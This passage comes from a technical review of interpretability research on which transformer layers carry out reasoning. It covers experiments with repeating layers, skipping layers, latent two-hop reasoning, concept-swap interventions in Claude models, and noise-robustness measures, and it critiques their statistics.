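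The comparison supports a shared format for meaning, but none of the four texts requires reasoning. Subtracting the average also exaggerates the contrast. The four resulting vectors add to zero, so if translations point in similar directions, the other pairs must on average point in opposite ones. Ng interprets those opposite directions as the model actively separating meaning from language.

The search for the best block was large. Ng measured 4,643 configurations, including 448 that repeated one layer up to eight times and 3,024 that combined several blocks, mostly using 16 math questions and 16 EQ-Bench scenarios. Ng then retested 397 of the best on 120 math questions and 139 scenarios. Four of them offered the best trade-off between performance and added layers:

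| Repeated layers | Added layers | Math gain (points) | EQ-Bench gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| 31 to 33 | 3 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| 30 to 34 | 5 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 26 to 33 | 8 | 2.8 | 10.1 |

The best combined gain fell from 24.0 points in the search to 12.9 in the retest. Picking the highest-scoring configuration would produce such a drop, though the larger retest also had a different mix of math problems. The remaining math gain of 2.8 points equals about three questions, and it still comes from the best of 397 configurations.

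Ng argues that the core reasoning unit is around layers 30 to 34. However, repeating layer 33 alone provides 94% of the EQ-Bench gain and 64% of the math gain from repeating the eight-layer block. If the unit worked only as a whole, repeating just one of its layers shouldn't provide most of the benefit.

### Gains in small models and losses in larger ones

A full sweep takes many hours, so *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) tried to predict the best block from a model's internal states. The method looks for places where neighboring layers change the residual stream by similar amounts, and for places where the changes are unusually large. In all nine models tested, it picked one block in roughly the first quarter of the stack and another near the end. Both blocks are close to the regions Ng considers unsuitable for repetition.

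Panuganti calls both kinds of block "reasoning circuits". But in the model used to check this, the method found the same starting layer whether or not the sample texts involved reasoning, so it may detect a general feature of how the residual stream changes with depth.

Panuganti then repeated a block in each of six models and tested them on 250 questions. Of these, 100 came from GSM8K and the rest were about causes, logical deduction and dates.

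| Model | Intact | With repeated block | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

The four models with up to 3 billion parameters gained 0.4 to 10 points, and the two larger ones lost 1.6 and 5.6. With 250 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so only TinyLlama's gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. Even that gain may be inflated, because TinyLlama's best block was fourth in the method's ranking, which means Panuganti tried several blocks.

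The intact models' scores are also odd, because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 3-billion and 7-billion versions by about 10 points. Panuganti mainly checked whether the expected answer appeared in the text, so the test may partly measure how a model writes its answers. The pattern also doesn't extend to larger models. Panuganti tested nothing above 14 billion parameters, and Ng reports gains at 27 and 72 billion.

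Repeating layers appeared to help much more on a short reasoning test, where the best of 12 configurations raised Mistral-7B's score from 29.4% to 70.6%. However, the model did worse on the 250 questions. All the scores Panuganti reports for the short test are multiples of 1/17, so it probably had 17 questions, which would make the gain seven more correct answers.

The small number of questions also weakens the claim that blocks have precise boundaries. In Qwen2.5-7B, repeating layers 3 to 5 kept the reasoning score at 100%, while repeating a block slightly further up lowered it to 94.1%. Panuganti cites this as sharp sensitivity to position, but the difference is one question out of 17. The sweep also tested only ten configurations, in steps of five layers, so it skipped most possible blocks.

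### Too many full steps

Other researchers found that plain repetition hurts performance. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tested every choice of start and end layer in Gemma-2-2B, running each block of layers three times. Every configuration lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and some brought it close to chance. Sun and colleagues replaced a group of middle layers in Llama2-7B with copies of the central layer, which did much more damage than skipping the group. The copies pushed the hidden states away from their normal range, and the variance of the states exploded in the last two layers.

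Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain this damage by comparing a block to one step of Euler's method, a simple way to follow a curve numerically. The method calculates the direction at the current point, takes a straight step and calculates the direction again. Smaller steps follow the curve more closely. On this view, a normal pass through a block is one full step, and plain repetition takes a second full step that goes past the intended endpoint. Chen and colleagues instead divide the original step into K smaller ones:

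new x = x + F(x) / K

Suppose the state is the single number 8 and the block adds F(x) = −x/2:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pass | 8 − 4 | 4 |
| Plain repetition | 8 − 4 − 2 | 2 |
| Two half steps | 8 − 2 − 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Exact curve | 8 · e^(−0.5) | about 4.85 |

In training, the later layers learned to work with results like 4. The half steps stay close to that, while plain repetition moves far from it, which explains why smaller steps are safer. It doesn't explain why they should improve the model, because the later layers learned to use 4, not the more exact 4.85. In a tiny network that Chen and colleagues trained as an illustration, two half steps did less harm than two full ones, but both were worse than a normal pass. The average squared error was 0.015 for the normal pass, 0.36 for two half steps and 2.88 for two full steps.

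Much of the evidence against plain repetition comes from running a block more than twice. Four plain passes through a block in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lowered its average score by 10.2 points. For two passes in Qwen3-1.7B, one table in the paper lists a gain of 0.51 points with plain repetition and 0.55 with half steps. The 0.51 may be mislabeled, because elsewhere the paper gives it as the gain from half steps. If the table is correct, half steps make little difference for two passes, and the paper's results don't conflict with Ng's.

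### How large the gains are

Chen and colleagues usually repeat four layers near the middle of the stack. Their largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved by 2.64 points, from 57.1% to 59.8%. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 stayed within 0.3 points and 6 got worse.

The paper says these results come from a single recipe, without tuning for each combination, but its appendix describes a search for each combination over the block's position and width, the number of passes and other settings. The search covered about 720 cases, or 16 per combination. For Llama-3.2-3B, the reported results use blocks that start at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the benchmark. Changing one setting, which controls what a repeated layer stores for later tokens, reduced the MMLU-Pro gain from 2.64 points to 1.00. The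 researchers did recheck the leading candidates on about 14,000 MMLU questions, which eliminated some whose gains did not carry over. For example, one block gained 1.33 points on the search tasks but lost 1.21 on MMLU.

Chen and colleagues fixed the settings for Qwen3-30B-A3B before testing, so its results give a fairer estimate. Eight of 19 tasks improved, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) later tested the damped loop on Qwen3-4B with 4,145 questions, and accuracy rose from 63.81% to 65.04%, or about 51 more correct answers. The questions came from benchmarks that Chen and colleagues had also used, so this result confirms that the gain is repeatable but is weaker evidence about new tasks.

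Most of these tests are multiple choice. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) tested written solutions, repeating nine of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K (p = 0.06) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH500 (p = 0.74), but neither gain was statistically significant. Running a larger model, Qwen3-14B, was a better use of the extra computing time.

### A reasoning unit or a finer step

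Ng's explanation is that the model gets a second run of an indivisible reasoning unit. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the model follows a smooth path more accurately. They lead to different predictions:

| Test | Reasoning unit run twice | Finer numerical step |
|---|---|---|
| Move the block by one layer | The gain disappears | The gain changes gradually |
| Test tasks without reasoning | Little or no gain | Similar gains are possible |
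| Repeat random middle blocks of the same length | Most don't help | Many help |
| Repeat each layer in place | The gain disappears | The gain remains |

The results on boundaries and random blocks mostly support the finer-step explanation. Chen and colleagues tried 16 four-layer blocks in Qwen3-4B-Base, and 13 helped, at depths from 19% to 83% of the stack. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, 9 of 17 helped. In Ng's sweep, repetition also improved math over a broad middle region, although the useful region for EQ-Bench was narrower. But small steps change the state less than full ones, so they may blur a boundary that plain repetition would reveal.

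In Qwen3-1.7B, the number of repeated layers does matter. Repeating four layers with half steps gained 0.55 points, repeating six lost 0.82, and repeating the whole model lost 27.7. A reasoning unit of a certain size could produce this pattern, but so could the larger disturbance from repeating more layers.

The gains aren't limited to reasoning either. Ng's largest improvements were on EQ-Bench, and Chen and colleagues improved scores on science facts and on predicting the last word of a passage. They point out that the gains within MMLU were concentrated in science and math subjects, with college physics rising 5.88 points. But MMLU has 57 subjects, many with only 100 to 300 questions, so some large gains will occur by chance. The overall MMLU average in that test fell by 0.11 points. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, the largest gain was in global facts.

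Repeating each layer in place is a more direct test of whether a block is indivisible. If the layers are A, B and C, the model runs A, A, B, B, C, C instead of A, B, C, A, B, C. With half steps in Qwen3-1.7B, this scored 56.3% on the 16 search tasks, compared with 56.1% for repeating the whole block, though the advantage disappeared on MMLU. A recipe that works only in sequence should suffer more from this change. (The result can be very different for a model trained with loops: in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026), repeating the block gained 8.7 points and repeating its layers in place gained only 0.8 to 1.7.)

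If the finer-step explanation were right, more accurate numerical methods should improve the model more. In the example above, a standard fourth-order method gives 4.85, almost exactly the right endpoint. But in Qwen3-1.7B, three such methods scored 0.65 to 0.92 points below the simple half steps, and slightly below the unmodified model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the block doesn't behave like a smooth equation. *Evolving Loop Programs* got its best result, 65.48%, with a third-order method, but the program also repeated two blocks instead of one and came from an automated search.

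Gradual refinement may explain the results better than either account. On that view, a small extra push from almost any middle layer could help, even if the layers don't follow a smooth path. Lys and colleagues tested whether the direction of the push matters. They averaged the repeated states with the normal one, then compared this with adding random noise of the same size. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 25.0% normally, 26.0% with the averaged states and 24.8% with noise, each with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The averaged states did better than noise in most of their comparisons, but the gaps were small.

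### A block can tolerate repetition without reasoning

A model can run a block twice without harm if the block can process its own output and the later layers can still use the result. Harmless repetition is evidence that the block's input and output share a format, but it does not show what the block does. For example, a block whose update F(x) is always zero could run any number of times without changing the state.

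Repeating a block could also ruin the answer even when the block does exactly the calculation the problem requires. Suppose a block multiplies 7 by 8 and replaces the 7 with 56. On a second pass, it might multiply 56 by 8 and get 448. A block that causes errors when repeated may therefore be just as important for reasoning as one that doesn't.

Repeating layers is more informative when it improves performance than when it leaves performance roughly unchanged, because the second pass must have changed something useful. That change need not be better reasoning, however. Sukthanker and Cameron found that many loops improved perplexity only by making an overconfident model less certain. In a 0.8-billion-parameter model that they trained with a loop, part of the gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have hit the length limit.

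To test whether a block of layers is a reasoning unit, researchers could measure the effects of removing it and of repeating it, then compare them with the effects for every other block of the same length. These experiments would need the same controls for selection bias and answer length as removal studies. If the block is a real reasoning unit, removing it should mainly hurt reasoning tasks, repeating it should mainly help them, and shifting the block by one layer should weaken both effects.

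## Which layers build on which, and whether harder problems use more depth

A drop in accuracy after removing a layer doesn't show which other layers were using its output. Csordás and colleagues measured this dependence by skipping one layer and recording how much the output of every later layer changed. They found that later layers depend little on the output of layers in the upper half of the model, and that harder problems don't use more layers. However, other experiments have found reasoning steps that happen in order, in successively later layers, within a single forward pass.

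### Skipping one layer and measuring the others

Let c(l) = a(l) + m(l) be what layer l adds to the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues ran a text through the model and recorded c(l) at every layer. They then ran the same text with layer s skipped, recorded the new additions c′(l), and calculated for every later layer

change(s, l) = ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If a layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 1) after the skip, the difference is (0, 3) and the change is 3/5 = 0.6. A value of 0 means that skipping layer s did not change what layer l adds.

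The change varies from token to token. The researchers kept the largest value across all tokens and texts, because a model may need some deep layers only rarely. For Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, the texts were 10 GSM8K problems.

In a second version of the test, the researchers skipped layer s at every position up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect only on later tokens. The runs with and without the skip used the same text, so the skipped layer could affect those tokens only through attention.

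| Skipped layer | Effect on later layers, all tokens | Effect on later layers, future tokens only | Effect on predictions, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first half | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| In the second half | Weak | Almost none, except for a few layers at the very top | About as strong |

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the prediction of the current token and doesn't compute results for later tokens to reuse. The logit lens supports this, since its predictions start to approach the model's final ones from about the middle of the stack.

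Part of the pattern follows from how the model is built. In the second half, each layer's addition is much smaller relative to the residual stream, so skipping a layer changes the next layer's input less. Later layers also have fewer chances to affect future tokens. Attention can first use what layer 75 added at an earlier position in layer 76, which leaves five layers that can use it, compared with seventy for what layer 10 added.

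To find direct links, the researchers subtracted one layer's addition from the input of a single later layer and didn't let the change spread any further. Only some pairs of layers showed strong links, and those layers weren't always close together. This fits the long-range matches that Wang found in the weights of GPT-2 small.

The contrast between the halves also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and less strongly in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers had little effect on one another across token positions. The model began to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer did most of the combining. Removing that layer would probably damage any task that depends on earlier text, so a researcher running a layer sweep could easily mistake it for a reasoning layer.

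### The depth score

Within one pass, a step that uses an earlier result has to happen in a higher layer. Problems with more steps should therefore make more use of high layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score:

depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the importance of layer l, measured by how much skipping that layer affects later layers at future tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. If layers 10, 20 and 30 have importance 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and every other layer has importance 0, the score is 5 + 6 + 6 = 17.

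The researchers tested Llama and Qwen models on 20 problems from each difficulty level of MATH and 20 questions for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. The depth score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of hops in any of the models. They infer that models process everything with a fixed amount of computation, rather than breaking a problem into subproblems and combining the results.

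That is a strong conclusion to draw from 20 examples per level. Averaging over layers can also hide a change in the computation. If an easy problem uses only layer 20 and a two-step problem uses layers 10 and 30 equally, both have a score of 20. But Csordás and colleagues also plotted the importance of each layer separately and saw no such shift, so averaging probably isn't the main problem.

Taking the maximum over tokens is a bigger limitation. The maximum is suited to testing the claim that models make little use of the second half of their layers, because a low maximum means that no token in the sample showed a large effect. It is much less suited to comparing easy and hard problems, because an easy solution with one token that needs deep computation can have the same maximum as a hard solution with fifty such tokens.

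The maximum can also exaggerate a difference. When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B further on arithmetic, the maximum suggested that the model used much more of its depth, but individual examples showed this increase only at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

The depth score also measures only effects on future tokens, so it leaves out computation that a model does for the token it is about to predict. If the model combines its intermediate results at the last position of a question and then answers, the score misses that step. The paper doesn't report how many questions the models answered correctly. There is no reason to expect deeper computation on a four-hop question from a model that can't solve it in one pass.

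In a separate test, Csordás and colleagues erased one token's state at one layer by replacing it with an average state. In an arithmetic problem, erasing any of the numbers affected the result until about the middle layer, even for the numbers that a step-by-step calculation would use first. They interpret this as evidence that the model doesn't calculate in steps. But the model might copy all the numbers to the last position and combine them there in order. Erasing a number at its original position would then show only when the copying ended.

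Their results don't settle why deeper models do better. Among 132 open-weight base models, depth predicted benchmark performance even after the researchers accounted for width. They propose that deeper models do the same computation in smaller steps. As evidence, they trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen2.5-14B from those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. This comparison used one pair of models, and similar states at similar depths don't rule out extra computation in the larger model.

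### Two hops at successive depths

Biran and colleagues looked directly for the order of steps in two-hop questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The table shows, only for questions the model answered correctly, the average layer at which Patchscopes first recovered the bridge entity (Lennon) at the end of the first hop, and the answer (Ono) at the last position.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity | Answer |
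|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (28% of depth) | 16.2 (51%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (19%) | 16.9 (42%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 13.5 (42%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (34%) | 30.7 (38%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (17%) | 14.1 (44%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (14%) | 13.5 (38%) |

The bridge entity came before the answer in every model, though by less than four layers in Llama 3 70B. The two columns average over different questions, because Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity in 46% to 75% of cases and the answer in 71% to 86%. The order is therefore well supported for five of the models and less certain for Llama 3 70B.

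These results are consistent with the weak influence of later layers that Csordás and colleagues found. Both hops become readable in roughly the first half of the layers, so a model could combine two facts there and use the remaining layers to refine the prediction. The depth score also leaves out the last position, where the second hop happens.

Biran and colleagues argue that models fail two-hop questions when they resolve the first hop too late. In four of the six models, the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop) appeared at a later layer on failed questions than on correctly answered ones, three layers later in Llama 3 8B. But it appeared slightly earlier on failed questions in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

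Their main test of this idea is back-patching, which copies a later layer's state into an earlier one. At the last position of the question, back-patching worked best when it copied states from upper layers into low ones. We would expect this if the model needed more layers to finish the second hop.

A 32-layer model has about 500 ways to pair a later layer with an earlier one, and an 80-layer model has more than 3,000. With so many pairs to try, some successes could come from disturbing a wrong answer rather than from giving the model more layers. Copying in states from unrelated questions would show how often this happens.

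*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model represented Texas internally before it answered "Austin". Replacing that representation with one of California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This shows that the model used the intermediate step, which Patchscopes alone can't establish.

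### Intermediate concepts in Claude models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later ran such replacements on many more questions. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked their main results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They read the models' states with a modified logit lens.

The ordinary logit lens ignores what the remaining layers would do to a state. To correct for this, the researchers calculated a matrix J(l) for each layer. It describes how a small change to the stream at layer l changes the final stream, at the same position or a later one, averaged over 1,000 texts. The new lens, which they call the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the vocabulary a score:

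token scores = W · norm(J(l) · h(l))

W is the output matrix, and "norm" is the usual rescaling before the output. If J(l) leaves the state unchanged, this is the ordinary logit lens. Words score high when the state makes the model more likely to write them, now or later in the text.

The readings were mostly meaningless in the first third of the stack. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, they named concepts related to the task, often ones that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, they switched to the next word. The researchers call the middle range a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience in which a thought becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. (They take no position on whether the models have experiences.)

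The researchers acknowledge that the lens might fail in early layers. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to recover bridge entities in much earlier layers, although in other models. But one test that didn't use the lens also found a change at 38% of the depth. The researchers mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the state changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

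Each word corresponds to a direction in the stream, so the researchers could swap one concept for another. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they measured the state along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged. Sonnet then answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials with Haiku and 70% with Sonnet and Opus.

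A swap could also work if the direction for "spider" partly encoded the number 8. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which each kind of swap worked. The intermediate-concept swap worked about 17% earlier in the stack, so the model was using the concept before it had computed the answer.

Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing any steps. At the last position, the first intermediate result, 21, became the top reading at around 71% of the model's depth. The second, 42, did so about eight percentage points deeper, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that the calculation depended on these depths.

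Here the model combines intermediate results well into the second half of its layers, where Csordás and colleagues found little such activity in Llama. The models may differ, but the texts were also different. A written GSM8K solution usually proceeds one operation at a time, so a model reading it may never have to chain three operations in a single pass.

The concepts the lens can read occupy only a small part of the state. For 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers split the representation of each intermediate concept into the part the lens could read, about 10% to 15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when they also held the readable part at its normal value. So this kind of reasoning depends on a small set of directions, but those directions matter across more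 than half of the layers.

To measure how much Sonnet's performance depends on its most active concepts, Gurnee and colleagues removed the top 10 at every token over a range of layers, except for words the model was about to write. Removing concepts over the widest range of layers reduced two-hop accuracy to almost zero, but scores hardly changed on MMLU, sentiment classification and questions whose answers the model could copy from a text. Sonnet also did much worse at decoding ciphers, completing analogies, translating and answering trivia questions.

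The damage isn't specific to reasoning, since it also affected trivia questions, which mostly need recall. In the tasks where performance held up, the model could choose an option or copy a phrase, while in the tasks where performance fell, it had to produce its own answer. As with layer removal, then, the answer format may explain some of the contrast. It can't explain all of it, because Sonnet did much better on GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

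### Telling reasoning operations apart

Middle layers also stand out in studies of written reasoning. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could identify the kind of step a model was writing from the model's states. GPT-5 divided solutions to math and theorem problems into passages and labeled each passage as one of eight kinds of step, including recalling a formula, making a deduction, doing arithmetic and breaking a problem into parts. The researchers trained the probe on the states from some passages and tested it on others.

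The probe's score is how often it ranked a random passage of the right kind above a random passage of another kind, so guessing would give 0.5. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B, the score was highest in the middle layers. Much of the information about a passage's kind is available from the text alone. For Qwen3-8B, a probe on the model's states scored 0.937, while a classifier given only the words scored 0.849 and one given only the passage's position in the solution scored 0.718.

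The states contain information about more than the current word. In middle layers, the same word was represented differently depending on the operation, and the probe still worked on most passages with vocabulary typical of another operation. The labels are somewhat unreliable, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages.

In the main test, the researchers took each state from the middle of a passage, where the model has already written half of the step and can recognize it from its own text. A state at the first token of a passage is better evidence of what the model will do next. When the researchers stopped that token from attending to the previous 30 tokens, its state matched the coming operation less well, so the preceding reasoning helps form this representation.

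The study didn't test whether changing the representation would make the model write a different kind of step. The probe also identified operations almost as well when the model carried them out incorrectly, with a score of 0.955 compared with 0.971 for correct steps in the same solutions. A middle layer can therefore represent that a step is arithmetic without doing the arithmetic.

### Training models to use later layers

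How much a transformer uses its later layers depends partly on its training. In small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used more depth. The models used more of their layers for the answer when they did not also learn to predict the question. Ordinary language models learn to predict all of their training text, much of which is as unpredictable as the wording of a question, and this may take up capacity in the upper layers.

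*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary training with two methods that repeat layers. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times in each pass. A depth-grown model starts training with few layers and adds more by copying the middle ones, and the copies can then develop separately. All the models in the table take 24 layer steps per pass, and the percentages are accuracy.

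| Model | Layers with their own weights | Math word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Depth-grown | 24 | 18.2% | 48.0% |
| 4 layers run six times | 4 | 3.4% | 33.8% |
| 8 ordinary layers around 4 layers run four times | 12 | 6.9% | 39.9% |

The simple reasoning tasks include copying words and following variable assignments, such as finding c given a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b. The depth-grown model and both looped models had higher depth scores than the standard model, and their predictions kept changing until later layers.

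Using later layers more didn't always make a model better. The model with four separate layers did about as well as the standard model on the simple tasks and much worse on word problems. It has far fewer weights, which probably limits what it can learn. A standard model with four layers scored 16.6% on the simple tasks, so running the layers repeatedly helped a model of that size. The depth-grown model did better than the standard one on both kinds of task, and this comparison is fairer because both models have 24 separate layers.

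Kapl and colleagues also found that the residual stream grew more slowly in the looped and depth-grown models, so each later layer can change the stream's direction more. This suggests that later layers in standard models contribute little partly because the stream is already so large when it reaches them.

### Where a written solution is computed

When a model writes out a reasoning step, that text becomes input to its first layer. If Opus 4.5 wrote "4 + 17 = 21" before continuing with the problem above, it could do the multiplication at the same depth as the addition. When it calculated without writing anything down, the multiplication had to happen in later layers than the addition.

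A hard problem can therefore take more passes without using higher layers in any of them. This is a simple explanation for why the depth score didn't rise with MATH difficulty, since the text included written solutions. An 80-layer model that writes 200 tokens goes through up to 16,000 layer steps in sequence, so we have to give both the token and the layer to say where it carried out one step of a solution. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that the depth of the attention heads didn't follow the order of the decisions in written proofs.

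Upper layers can also influence the rest of a solution through the tokens the model writes. Csordás and colleagues kept the text fixed, so a late layer's effect on the choice of a digit couldn't change the input to the next step. When a model writes freely, the digit it chooses becomes part of that input. A layer may thus have almost no effect on future tokens in their test and still ruin a solution when researchers remove it, as happened with layer 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

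The results on GSM8K under concept removal support this account. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model has less need to hold intermediate results in its middle layers when it writes them down. If so, disrupting those layers would impair written reasoning less than the same calculation done silently, even if both use the same layers for each operation.

How much this matters depends on how much a model writes. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Such models must fit more steps into each forward pass, where the order of the layers limits what they can compute. The layer-skipping results come from Llama 3.1 (2024) and Qwen 3 (2025), so they may understate how many steps the newest models can combine before writing anything.

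## Whether different measurements pick the same layers

Experiments that place an ability at different depths usually differ in model, task and method, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on the same models. These models could solve a math problem but failed when its text contained typos, and each method identified a different set of layers as responsible for the failure.

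A model can fail on noisy text for reasons other than poor reasoning. A layer that recognizes "appels" as "apples" could matter a lot in this study but do nothing to work out how many apples are left. The study is therefore more useful for testing the methods than for locating reasoning.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

Labiosa and colleagues added six kinds of noise to GSM8K problems, including typos, errors typical of scanned text, and homophones. For each layer, they measured three things:

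- Sensitivity is how far the noise moves the layer's state. They averaged the state over all tokens and calculated 1 − cos(clean state, noisy state), which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.
- Causality is the share of failures fixed by patching in one layer's clean state. A failure is a problem that the model solves in its clean version but not in its noisy one.
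- Repair is the gain in accuracy on noisy problems from an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the attention parts of about five neighbouring layers. They trained the adapter on noisy problems with clean solutions and left the rest of the model unchanged.

To check the patching, they also patched all layers at once, which should fix almost every failure. They trusted a model's results only if this fixed at least 80% of its failures. Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) reached 100% and Llama-3-8B reached 90%, but the other three models fell below 80%. Typos often change how a word splits into tokens, so the clean and noisy states may not have lined up in those models.

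The table shows the rank correlations between the three measures across layers. A value of −1 means that two measures rank the layers in exactly opposite orders.

| Model | Failures fixed by patching all layers | Sensitivity and causality | Sensitivity and repair | Causality and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | −0.88 | −0.55 | +0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 | +0.63 | −0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.75 | +0.69 | −0.73 |
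| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | +0.03 | +0.41 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | +0.39 | +0.09 | +0.74 |

In the two models that passed the check, noise changed the hidden states most at the layers where patching in clean states helped least. Patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3-8B. But until the late layers, the states were similar for problems the model went on to solve and problems it went on to fail. In Phi-3.5, the two groups were nearly indistinguishable up to layer 14 for most kinds of noise, and the difference was largest from layer 28 onwards.

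### One process can produce opposite curves

These results can both be correct. Suppose a typo causes a small error at the bottom layer, and each later layer doubles it. Over four layers the error is 1, 2, 4 and 8, so sensitivity is highest at the top. A clean patch at the bottom removes the error before it grows or spreads to other tokens, so causality is highest there.

This pattern is probably stronger when the model writes out a solution. As it writes, attention at each layer draws on that layer's states for the problem text. Patching those states at layer 30 corrects only what later layers use, so attention in earlier layers still draws on noisy states, whereas a patch at layer 1 corrects nearly all of them. Patching early layers should therefore tend to help more, even if those layers have no special role in handling typos.

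A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, fits this account less well. It has 48 layers and passed the patching check with 85%. Its best single layer was 23, where a patch fixed 82% of failures. Patches fixed an average of 73% in the bottom third of layers, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the top third. Random patches fixed 20.5% of failures in this model, so some of its recoveries did not depend on the clean state. Labiosa and colleagues treat this model as a consistency check and leave it out of the correlations.

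The correlations are fragile. Neighbouring layers have similar values, and the researchers estimate that one model's layers provide only three to five independent observations. Five independent values would fall in reverse order by chance once in 120 tries, so the reported p-values below 0.001 look too low. A curve that rises with depth will also correlate negatively with any curve that falls, whatever the two measure.

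The result for Phi-3.5 is also odd given the two patterns of sensitivity that Labiosa and colleagues describe. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the effect of noise builds up with depth, while in Phi and Gemma it is large in the early layers and then shrinks. If both sensitivity and causality are highest early in Phi-3.5, we would expect a positive correlation, not −0.88. A sharp spike in sensitivity at the very first layers followed by a slow rise could explain the figure, but then Phi would resemble Llama more than the two patterns suggest.

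Sensitivity also seems to depend little on the task. In Phi-3.5 and Mistral, the curves for GSM8K, MMLU and a third set of reasoning problems had nearly the same shape, with correlations above 0.95. Because the measure gives nearly the same curve for general knowledge and arithmetic, it can't show which layers handle either one. More disturbance also doesn't mean more errors. With three further kinds of typo, the final states of Llama-3-8B moved about five times as far as those of Phi-3.5, but Llama still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved without noise, while Phi solved only 60% to 72% of its own.

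### Adapters that made things worse

Adapters in the early and middle layers lowered accuracy on noisy problems, although one might expect adapters to work best in the early layers if a clean patch does. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the six kinds of noise and three training runs.

| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
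| 0 to 4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5 to 9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10 to 14 (8 to 11 in Qwen) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not tested |
| 15 to 19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20 to 24 (20 to 23 in Qwen) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27 to 31 (24 to 27 in Qwen) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

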